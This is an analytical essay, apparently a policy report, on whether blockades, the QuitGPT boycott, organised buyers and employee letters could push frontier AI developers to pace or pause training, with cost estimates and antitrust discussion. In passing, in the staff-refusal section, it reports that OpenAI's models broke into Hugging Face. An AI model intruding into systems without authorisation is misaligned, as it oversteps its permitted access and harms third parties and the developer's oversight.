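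Statements by several leaders suggest they think they are already in the third case. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He proposed evaluators inside each company, then common limits among developers in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", though neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people.

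None of these statements is a promise to stop frontier development if everyone else does. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly describes pacing in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) as labs giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. That would satisfy few of the marchers, though it may be the form of slowdown that would cost the companies least.

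A shared slowdown favors whichever developer is ahead because it freezes the ranking. A developer in third or fourth place would give up its chance of catching up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's fears may be genuine but notes that his company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Share listings add to the pressure to keep going, and OpenAI has yet to list. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubts that commercial rivals can hold back during a gold rush.

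### China, verification and antitrust law

If American developers all slowed down, they could still face a Chinese rival that did not. Donald Trump answered Amodei's first essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese state media called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. In its essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead and that they have a substantial lead in computing power. Amodei replies to the objection that the United States can restrain China by other means, such as controls on chip exports, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

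The cost of an American slowdown to a developer depends on how long the American lead over Chinese models would last. While Chinese models remain clearly worse, few American customers will switch to them, and an American slowdown costs each firm about as little as a worldwide one. Once the slowdown has used up the lead, customers will start to switch. The China objection is therefore weak against a pause of several weeks but strong against one of several years.

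The New Indian Express describes a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. It reports that in the Leuven model, the laggard stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. If the model is right, sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing would do more for a joint slowdown than export controls would.

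A limit on AI development would be harder to verify than most arms agreements. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, but left out underground tests, which they could not detect. Amodei compares his proposed limit on AI that improves itself to later missile treaties, but satellites can count missiles. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes, according to The New Indian Express. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, so they are worth more than their low cost suggests. They could check whether American firms kept a promise, but no Chinese company has offered to let them in.

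In the United States, an agreement to pause might also be illegal. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a deal to limit output without asking whether it had a good purpose. Felstead argues that a joint pause could look like such a deal. The Supreme Court has rejected a defence based on public safety, in a case where a society of engineers claimed that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. A developer that lost such a case could owe three times the damage it had caused, and its lawyers might advise against signing even if they expected to win.

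Features such as firm commitments, notices between companies and penalties for cheating would make a pause trustworthy, but they would also prove that an agreement existed. Felstead considers a scheme in which each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, who decides when that developer must stop. He thinks this is easier to defend than a direct agreement but still risky, because one firm's failed test would hold back another firm's products.

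In his view, a pause that each company chooses for itself under public pressure raises little legal concern because it involves no agreement. Protest could therefore give developers a lawful way to slow down at about the same time. The legality of a public promise to stop if rivals stop is less clear, since a regulator might read it as an offer to those rivals.

Some critics suspect that the companies want the legal exemption more than the pause. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and The American Conservative expects a cartel that would protect incumbents from newcomers. If they are right, the leading developers would gain from a coordinated slowdown, and premise 3 would fail completely for that demand. The developers' contracts are evidence against this, because a cartel that kept rivals out but stopped its members growing would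 still leave Anthropic with its computing bills.

Felstead prefers a statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at set danger thresholds. Developers that stopped because the law required it would not be conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The statute would also remove most of the advantage that American rivals could gain by continuing. However, he thinks it is the remedy least likely to be adopted soon.

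## Blocking offices

Premise 4 is that no plausible escalation would bring D near C. Testing it requires two values of C. The previous section estimated that a month's halt would cost a developer about $11 billion and a conditional pause pledge about $400 million. The test starts with physical disruption because StopAI claims that a small group could stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices.

### The locked door

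StopAI's best-known blockade took place on a Saturday, when few of OpenAI's staff were likely to be at work. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business*, OpenAI called 911, and officers told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain. The prosecutors gave no figure for lost work.

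Wynd Kaufmyn was the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She argued necessity, a defence that excuses illegal conduct if it prevents a more serious harm. The defence usually also requires that the defendant had no adequate lawful alternative, which is hard to show when the police have just offered one. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has long warned about AI, testified for her. The jury rejected the defence and convicted her on all four counts, which CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) lists as interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

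The judge then dismissed the count of interfering with a business. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* quotes Kaufmyn's lawyer as saying this was "because of first amendment issues". The First Amendment protects speech and assembly. Only the defence has publicly explained the dismissal. The other three counts stood, so the dismissal did not make blocking a door lawful.

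Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail. The judge sentenced her to 14 days, seven of which she had to serve, and let her do 128 hours of community service instead of paying fines. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Such orders make it hard for one person to blockade the same office twice. Her co-defendant, Guido Reichstadter, went to jail in December 2025 for allegedly breaching such an order.

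### Washington, Wall Street and a bridge

Protesters occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours on 10 August 2026. More than 30 students entered the lobby, and police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). The organisers included the Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI's chatbot. They addressed their slogan that month, "Dump Big Tech", to politicians, so OpenAI could not have met their demand by slowing down.

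The office was also a poor place to interrupt AI development. It takes up about 14,500 square feet on the building's fifth floor and has few desks, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Turns Penn Quarter Office Into AI Showroom For Power Brokers* (2026). OpenAI designed it to show its products to lawmakers and regulators. A closed lobby could have kept the company from holding some useful meetings, but Congress was in recess.

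Protesters blocked doors in two cities on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In San Francisco, police arrested and cited four StopAI members outside Anthropic's headquarters at the building owner's request, KTVU reported. In New York, police arrested at least four people who tried to block the entrance to Nasdaq's building in Times Square, according to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026). Nasdaq trades electronically, so buying shares did not require access to the building.

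The longest disruption by anyone connected with the groups affected drivers, who could not slow down AI development, rather than a developer. In May 2026 Reichstadter, whom StopAI says it had removed the year before, spent six days on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against AI and the war in Iran. TRT World's *Anti-war activist arrested after six days on top of 168’ bridge* (2026) reported that police closed lanes and that traffic jammed from time to time.

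### The price of a closed office

The cost of closing an office for a day is roughly

cost = N × w × s + security and legal costs,

where N is the number of people shut out, w is what each costs the company per day, and s is the share of their work that they cannot do elsewhere. Suppose a blockade shuts out 3,000 people who cost $4,000 a day each and can do 80% of their work from home. The company loses 3,000 × $4,000 × 0.2, or $2.4 million a day. At that rate, a blockade would take about 4,500 working days, or 18 years, to cost as much as a one-month halt.

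All three inputs are guesses, though the second can be checked. A cost of $4,000 per employee per working day comes to $1 million a year. According to press reports in late 2025, the average OpenAI employee received about $1.5 million a year in shares, so $7,000 a day may be closer once salary is included. The share of work lost is the least certain input. Software engineers can work from anywhere with a laptop, but some security-sensitive work may be possible only on site.

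Counting wages may also be the wrong method, because a developer expects its researchers' work to earn far more than they cost. The cost of the delay might be a better measure. If a closed office slowed development by 20%, five months of closure would set the company back by one month, a loss estimated at $11 billion. Each working day of closure would then cost about $105 million, over 40 times the wage-based figure.

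| Assumption | Cost per working day | Working days to match a one-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 a head, 20% of work lost | $2.4 million | About 4,500 |
| $7,000 a head, 20% of work lost | $4.2 million | About 2,600 |
| $4,000 a head, all work lost | $12 million | About 900 |
| Development slows by 20% | About $105 million | About 100 |

The figure in the last row is almost certainly too high. Training runs would continue in distant data centres, and a company losing $105 million a day would rent another building within the week and seek a court order against the protesters. Still, the row shows that the case against blockades depends more on how easily developers can work around them than on the size of the wage bill.

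Security and legal costs make little difference. If a developer spent an extra $10 million a year on guards and lawyers because of blockades, that would equal the cost of about four days of closure at the wage-based rate. The public paid for much of the response to StopAI's blockade, since city police cut the chain and the District Attorney's office prosecuted.

The actual protests cost far less than these hypothetical closures. At 150 square feet a person, OpenAI's Washington office would hold fewer than 100 people. If each lost a fifth of two hours' work, the occupation cost the company about $20,000, or roughly $1,500 for each person arrested. Matching the cost of a month's halt would take more than half a million such occupations.

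A conditional pause pledge would be much easier to win by blocking offices. Its expected cost to the developer, $400 million, equals the cost of about 170 days of closure at the wage-based rate, or only four days if closure slows development by 20%. But StopAI, which organised most of the blockades, would not end them in return for a pledge.

### A blockade campaign that lasted years

From 2017, opponents of High Speed 2 (HS2), a railway from London to the north of England, camped on the route, occupied trees and tunnels, and blocked the entrances to building sites. The protests were mostly peaceful, although HS2 Ltd, the state-owned company building the line, complained of abuse and damage. The company told the High Court that about 1,000 incidents had cost it some £122 million by the end of 2021. That is around £120,000 an incident, several times the estimate for the Washington occupation.

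HS2 was much more exposed to blockades than an AI developer is, because a railway has to follow its route and construction workers, unlike office staff, can't work from home. Even so, the £122 million that protests cost HS2 was well under 1% of the cost of the line. At the same yearly rate, protesters would need nearly 300 years to cost a developer $11 billion.

The campaign did not stop HS2 Ltd. In 2022 the High Court banned obstruction along the whole route, so protesters who continued could go to prison for contempt of court. The government cancelled the northern part of the line in 2023 and blamed rising costs, to which the protests had added very little. HS2 Ltd has a motive to overstate what protesters cost it, so the true cost may be even lower.

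### Arrests and penalties

Keeping an office closed also requires people who are willing to be arrested. In Washington, police made 13 arrests to end a two-hour occupation. At that rate, closing an office for an eight-hour day would take 52 arrests, and closing it for the roughly 100 days in the table's last row would take more than 5,000.

Extinction Rebellion came close to that number, with about 3,000 arrests in London during its two large waves of protest in April and October 2019. The same number of arrests would close a developer's office for about 58 working days, which would cost around $140 million in wages, or $6 billion if the closure slowed development by 20%. Both figures are below the cost of a month's halt, but the second far exceeds the cost of a pledge. AI safety groups are far from this scale, since only about 20 people came to the press conferences at the start and end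 of Kaufmyn's trial.

Britain has since made such protests riskier. Section 7 of the Public Order Act 2023 sets a maximum of 12 months in jail for interfering with key infrastructure, including roads. In December 2023 a court gave Stephen Gingell six months for joining a slow march of about 40 people along a London road, according to *Just Stop Oil activist jailed for six months*. He had pleaded guilty. Index on Censorship writes that British courts would once have punished similar direct actions with fines.

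Just Stop Oil, the group Gingell marched with, ended its campaign in 2025, saying it had won its demand for an end to new oil and gas licences. Index on Censorship noted that at the last march, as many people carried pictures of jailed activists as signs about the climate. If the penalties did wear the group down, they did so after the government had changed its policy, although the oil companies had not given in.

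American prosecutors have sometimes brought much heavier charges, with mixed results. Georgia charged opponents of "Cop City", a police training centre near Atlanta, with racketeering, a charge that states developed for organised crime. A judge said in September 2025 that he would dismiss the racketeering charges, and the state promised to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Georgia Judge to Toss Landmark Racketeering Charges Against ‘Cop City’ Protestors* (2025). In June 2026 another judge dismissed felony charges against three activists, a week after federal prosecutors had charged two of them with arson and intimidation, according to Mainline's *Judge dismisses charges against Stop Cop City activists* (2026). Such cases can take up years of a defendant's life even when the defendant wins.

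San Francisco's penalties are mild by comparison. Seven days in jail would not deter someone as committed as Kaufmyn, but it might deter an engineer with a work visa or a young family. A blockade needs new volunteers after each round of arrests, so the penalty matters most for its effect on people who have never broken the law in a protest.

### What the trial won in publicity

Activists also argue that the publicity from blockades matters more than the small cost to developers. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports their claim that blocking OpenAI's doors had won attention "around the world" and led to a subpoena for Sam Altman. A member of their legal team served it on Altman while he was on stage in November 2025. A judge quashed it the following month, so Altman never testified.

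The jailing attracted attention abroad. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* ("The first in the world", 2026) covered it in Israel, and NDTV in India relayed a Guardian report in which David Krueger suggested that Kaufmyn might become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". In the United States, Democracy Now! reported it. A criminal case also produces news on several dates, from arrest to jail. In King's study of boycotts, companies were more likely to give in when coverage continued.

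But a trial does not automatically attract coverage. When Kaufmyn's trial began, Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came to StopAI's press conference after receiving the press release. Most of the interest came later, because she was thought to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI, so the second will be less newsworthy. Attendance at StopAI's events did not grow during the case.

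Lawful protests can get attention with less legal risk. In the week of the Washington arrests, protesters dressed as rogue AI agents demonstrated at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle. The New York Post called the protest "cringeworthy", but GeekWire's *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* counted the national coverage as a win for the protesters. In late November, Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, openly relying on "bad press" for the company. Tom's Hardware covered the strike within days in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*.

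The activists are probably right that the publicity was worth more than the disruption, which was worth almost nothing. The coverage would raise D only if it lost OpenAI customers, staff or political support, and there is no sign that it did. Most reports were about a retired teacher and the general danger of AI, and few dwelt on OpenAI's conduct.

StopAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion about whom to target. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the group had begun demonstrating at City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". This moves StopAI closer to PauseAI's approach, although a city government has little power over AI development.

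### Threats, violence and the groups' standing

Threats of violence have hurt the groups' publicity more than any court has. The StopAI defendants had invited reporters to the courthouse steps on 21 November 2025 to hear about their trial, according to Techdirt. That day Sam Kirchner, one of the defendants, disappeared, and callers told police that he had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. The national news coverage of StopAI focused on Kirchner rather than the trial.

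Daniel Moreno-Gama, the 20-year-old suspect in the April 2026 attack on Altman's home, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over two years. PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence. He had also joined StopAI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. StopAI told him it would, and says he then stopped posting.

Holly Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when news of the attack broke. She told Goldman that she had to keep switching between that work and questions about the attack, and felt "smeared" by the connection. PauseAI US says it vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to keep extreme views out. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, said some members were anxious about the association, but that non-violent organising mattered all the more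 because it gave people "something other than violence to do".

Critics blame the groups' message. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, argues that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it wrong to blame the attacks on the existence of groups that want regulation or a pause, and warns that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. The suspect's manifesto warned of extinction, but Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) points out that hostility to AI had been growing for years for other reasons, such as lost jobs and environmental damage.

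The attack did not visibly reduce turnout. Stop the AI Race's San Francisco march in July, three months after the attack, drew at least as many people as the one in March. Any harm is more likely to affect meetings with politicians, which PauseAI depends on, and how guards and police react to the next group that sits down outside a developer's office.

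## Boycotts by customers

A boycott reduces a developer's revenue, whereas staff can make up most of the working hours lost to an office blockade by working from home. The largest boycott so far, the QuitGPT campaign against OpenAI, claimed more than four million participants in 2026, about ten thousand times the highest count for any AI safety march in San Francisco.

### What a lost subscriber costs

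The yearly loss from a consumer boycott is

loss = N × P × t,

where N is the number of paying customers who leave, P is the price of a year's subscription, and t is the share of the year they stay away. At $20 a month, the price of ChatGPT Plus, P is $240. A million subscribers who stay away all year cost a developer $240 million, about 0.3% of a $70 billion run rate. If they return after a month, they cost it $20 million. Taking away a tenth of that run rate would require about 29 million subscribers to leave for a full year.

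The loss of profit is smaller than the loss of revenue, because serving subscribers costs money. PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm, estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, at about 44%. At that margin, a million lost subscribers would reduce profit by about $106 million. The reduction would be larger for a developer tied to long computing contracts. When users of the free version leave, a developer loses only whatever it earns by showing them advertisements.

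### How QuitGPT grew

QuitGPT began in late January 2026 as a protest against OpenAI's politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump fund, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, citing MIT Technology Review. The organisers, dozens of left-leaning people in their teens and twenties, also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screened job applicants with a tool built on OpenAI's technology. On their website, Futurism reported, they blamed ChatGPT for mental-health crises and accused OpenAI's leaders of deception and recklessness.

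The claimed number of participants rose very fast, partly because the campaign changed what it was counting. In mid-February, more than 17,000 people had signed up on its website, although one of its Instagram posts had drawn 36 million views. Within days the campaign was claiming 700,000 participants, including people who had declared their support on social media, according to Financial News (2026). The 2.5 million it claimed in early March included anyone who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), though The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026) called them signatures. By June the claim had reached four million, according to Caswell's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026).

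The organisers' estimate of cancellations is far lower. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a non-profit that advises tech workers who want to disclose information, they said that 4.5 million people had joined and that the campaign had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations, or about one for every 22 participants. Psst.org had not verified either number. If all 200,000 stayed away for a year, OpenAI would lose $48 million, or 0.07% of a $70 billion run rate. The organisers also claimed to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, and $1.5 billion is about 31 times $48 million, so they may have multiplied the lost revenue by a ratio that investors use to value companies.

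Even 200,000 may be too high, because some of these people would have left anyway. Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer in Singapore, was already unhappy with ChatGPT's coding when he read about Brockman's donation, which he called "the straw that broke the camel's back". He counts toward the total only if he would otherwise have kept paying.

### The Pentagon deal

The campaign got its biggest boost from OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to guarantee that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. After the talks collapsed, Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's services. Hours later, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified military systems, according to Capacity's *OpenAI CEO updates ‘opportunistic and sloppy’ Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

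Nearly four times as many Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app on Saturday 28 February as on the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), a report from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. Downloads fell by 13% that day, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store.

These figures are more reliable than the campaign's, but they do not measure lost revenue. Lee reports percentages but not totals, so the number of people who removed the app is unknown. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and deleting the app does not cancel a subscription.

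Other measures moved much less. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13% on the Saturday, but many people use ChatGPT for work or study and would not have opened it that day anyway. The number was only 2% lower than in the previous week. Visits to the website fell by 17%, but that figure compares a Sunday with the Monday before. Worldwide, the app's daily users rose by 3% on Monday 2 March.

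### How long the effect lasted

Removals of the ChatGPT app stayed high for at least two weeks. They peaked at about 200% above average in the week of 9 to 15 March, according to *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), another Sensor Tower report. ChatGPT regained its lead in daily downloads sooner. Claude was ahead only from 1 to 5 March, and ChatGPT has led every day since, though by less than before. In April, removals were still 132% higher than a year earlier, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). Some increase was likely even without a boycott, because far more people had the app than a year earlier.

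ChatGPT was also losing market share before the boycott began. Three weeks before the Pentagon deal, Nolan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that its share of the chatbot app market had fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. By April it was 38.1%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). ChatGPT therefore lost about 2.0 percentage points a month in the year to January 2026 and about 2.4 a month over the next three months. If the earlier trend would have continued without it, the boycott accounts for about one point of the fall since January.

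Claude's rise in the App Store also had several causes. It had climbed a long way from 124th place in late January before the dispute with the Pentagon, helped by Super Bowl advertisements. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reports that Similarweb, which tracks web and app traffic, cautioned that factors other than the dispute may have contributed.

The boycott did not stop ChatGPT from growing. In May it became the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users. Growth in free users worldwide could hide a large loss of American subscribers, but neither OpenAI nor the app trackers have published a figure for one.

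### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI reopened the contract within three days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman had approached the Pentagon himself and that the two sides had agreed on new wording but had not yet formally signed it. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The text also covered personal data bought from brokers, which the first version had left out. Altman said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

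The organisers had demanded that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and that the company refuse to supply AI for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The wording Axios quoted covered only intentional surveillance. OpenAI kept the contract, and the boycott continued.

It is hard to say how much of the change the boycott caused. Journalists and civil liberties advocates were also attacking the deal, and Altman had said he shared Anthropic's worries about surveillance and autonomous weapons. He told employees that the hurried announcement "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Few cancellations can have affected OpenAI's income by then, so any pressure from the boycott came from harm to the company's reputation or from losses it expected later. This fits King's finding that press coverage predicted concessions to boycotts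 better than share prices did.

The result also fits the rule that a company concedes when D exceeds C. The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Fortune (2026), about four times the revenue the organisers estimated the boycott had cost OpenAI, so the company had no financial reason to give it up. Rewording the contract cost almost nothing once the Pentagon agreed, so even a small D was enough.

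### Where the customers went

QuitGPT never asked OpenAI to slow down, and its organisers told Psst.org that they were "not an anti-AI movement". They recommended Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, along with services such as Confer and Lumo that promise more privacy, according to Euronews (2026). Many of those who removed ChatGPT appear to have taken the advice and switched to Claude. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28% on 27 February and another 25% the next day.

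A customer who moves from ChatGPT to Claude hurts OpenAI but pays another frontier developer. The loss to frontier developers as a group is

group loss = N × P × t × (1 − q),

where q is the share of leavers who buy a similar subscription from a rival. If a million people leave OpenAI for a year and four in five switch to another frontier developer, OpenAI loses $240 million but the group loses only $48 million. Americans were using chatbot apps more in April than in February, so the boycott did not visibly reduce the use of AI.

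Customers who fear advanced AI and want to boycott every frontier developer would have to use weaker models or none, and people who rely on a chatbot seldom give it up. Apptopia found that almost no heavy users stop using AI apps altogether from one month to the next, whereas about half of casual users do. Heavy users are also the most likely to pay. QuitGPT's organisers quoted the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman's view that the best boycotts "are narrow, and they are easy", but a boycott of the whole industry in support of a slowdown would be broad and difficult.

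### What a boycott could win from one developer

Customers can punish one company more easily when it is easy to switch to another. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, said of QuitGPT that a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company but that a large enough one can. The number of cancellations needed depends on the demand, and the estimates of C in earlier sections can be converted into numbers of subscribers.

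| Demand | Concession cost | Subscribers who would have to leave for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the Pentagon contract | Up to $200 million | About 830,000 |
| Sign a conditional pause pledge | About $400 million | About 1.7 million |
| Halt training for one month | About $11 billion | About 46 million |
| Halt training for six months | About $46 billion | About 190 million |

A pledge would take about eight times as many cancellations as QuitGPT claims to have caused. That is a lot for a group with few members, but other consumer boycotts have been bigger. In 2023 American conservatives stopped buying Bud Light after the brand sent a personalised can to a transgender influencer. The brewer's American revenue fell by about 10% in the second quarter, and Modelo replaced Bud Light as the country's best-selling beer. Losing 10% of a $70 billion run rate for a year would cost a developer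 far more than the pledge, though less than a month's halt. Beer drinkers could switch brands as easily as chatbot users can, and the boycott did not reduce beer sales overall.

A boycott would be most likely to succeed if it demanded a change in one company's conduct that the company could easily make. Customers might ask a developer to restore a safety promise it had dropped, or to let outsiders test a model before release. If a rival already does this, the company can agree without falling behind, but it would fall behind if it halted training.

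Customers could also reward the first developer to sign the pledge. Claude gained subscribers partly because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. If 1.7 million people promised to switch to the first signatory, their subscriptions would cover the expected cost of signing.

### How much revenue comes from businesses

Consumers matter less to Anthropic than to OpenAI, whose largest source of revenue is paid ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Futurism. The research firm Sacra, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue, in the year to September 2026. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest.

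These figures work out to about $2.2 million per large customer and $230 per small one. Losing an average large customer would therefore cost Anthropic as much as losing more than 9,000 small ones. Anthropic would lose a tenth of the year's revenue if about 15 million small customers left, or if only 1,600 large ones did.

Anthropic's five largest customers have the most power. Their share of its revenue fell from 36% in the first quarter to about 21% in the third, although each spent more than ever, according to The Indian Express. At the third-quarter rate they pay about $14 billion a year, so if all five left for a year, Anthropic would lose more than the estimated cost of a month's halt. But companies that spend billions on Claude presumably build their own products with it, so leaving would hurt their own businesses, and they would probably buy from a rival.

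Business customers who pay by use, the source of most of Anthropic's revenue, can join a boycott by sending Claude less work, without cancelling anything. Some large customers have promised to spend a minimum amount over a year or more, which would delay the effect.

Anthropic may also give up revenue voluntarily. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $2 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is about 40 times what QuitGPT claims to have cost OpenAI. Anthropic expects stricter enforcement to reduce the share of its revenue that comes from such customers.

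### Organised buyers

An institution that buys AI for thousands of people can put more pressure on a developer than the same people acting separately. At the University of Edinburgh, one campaigner inspired by QuitGPT collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth over $1 million a year. If every signatory cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would lose $120,000 a year, less than an eighth as much. QuitGPT has organisers at Harvard, Stanford, Columbia and other American universities. The campaign did not claim that any university had ended a contract.

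In 2009 nearly 100 universities, pressed by students, ended or suspended licensing deals with Russell Athletic, a clothing company that had closed a factory in Honduras after its workers formed a union. That November the company agreed to rehire 1,200 of the workers. If 100 universities each cancelled a $1 million annual contract with an AI developer, the developer would lose $100 million a year, a quarter of the expected cost of a conditional pledge.

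Unions could bargain over the AI that their members' employers buy. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. The nurses' and teachers' unions that supported the October walkout could ask hospitals and schools for similar terms. Such terms would reduce a developer's sales by limiting how employers use AI, but they would not directly affect what the developer trains. Large companies have more buying power than unions or universities, but they have shown little sign of using it to ask for a slowdown.

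The US government acted as an organised buyer when it dropped Anthropic for OpenAI, but unlike AI safety protesters, it wanted fewer restrictions. It also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

Universities or governments that want a slowdown could use the rivalry between developers by agreeing as a group to buy only from those that had signed a conditional pause pledge or admitted outside evaluators. The first developer to qualify would gain the customers that the others lost, so customers' ability to switch would help the campaign. Signing a pledge does not make a model worse, so the buyers would not sacrifice quality. Buying only from developers that had stopped training would be harder, because the buyers' staff would be using older models while competitors used better ones.

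## Refusal by staff and resistance to data centres

A developer can advertise for new subscribers or rent another office, but experienced research teams and sites with a large electricity supply take much longer to replace, however much money it has. Pressure on either could therefore harm a developer far more than a blockade or a consumer boycott.

### What the staff asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for managing the pace of AI development across the whole frontier.

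*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list of signatories from that day, has 1,134 named or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the statement a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, four of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Recruiters and sales staff signed as well as researchers.

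*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, called the staff's letter the most important open letter in years, but stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare mechanisms for future coordination and were not asking for a change of pace now. The signatories also disagreed with one another. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked one.

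Two of their employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, issued supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to Gold's (2026) CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

The letter put no pressure on the chief executive, who had signed it. None of the signatories threatened to strike, resign or refuse a task, so it added nothing to D. It may have lowered C a little, because a developer has more reason to expect its rivals to keep an agreement if it knows that their senior researchers want coordination. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the start-up Thinking Machines, signed partly for that reason.

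Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories stayed anonymous, even though the request was mild and several of their bosses had signed. Some may have worried more about the government or the public than about their employer. Still, a letter that management opposed would probably attract fewer names.

### Appeals to quit

Protesters at the march on 17 September called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs and push for internationally agreed limits, Africanews reported. So far, staff who resigned over safety have left individually or in small groups, and the best-known resignations helped a rival or won something minor.

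Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable models, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month and signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee two years later. His departure hurt OpenAI but did not slow the industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released its former staff from them, which was a real concession but cost the company almost nothing.

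There is also a case against quitting. The employees most likely to answer the protesters' call are those who worry most about the technology. If they leave one by one, the developer replaces them with people who worry less, and fewer cautious people take part in the next debate about whether to release a model. Former employees can speak freely to journalists and legislators, which may be worth more than arguing their case internally. But a group that stays and refuses a particular task would put more pressure on the company than the same number of people resigning at different times.

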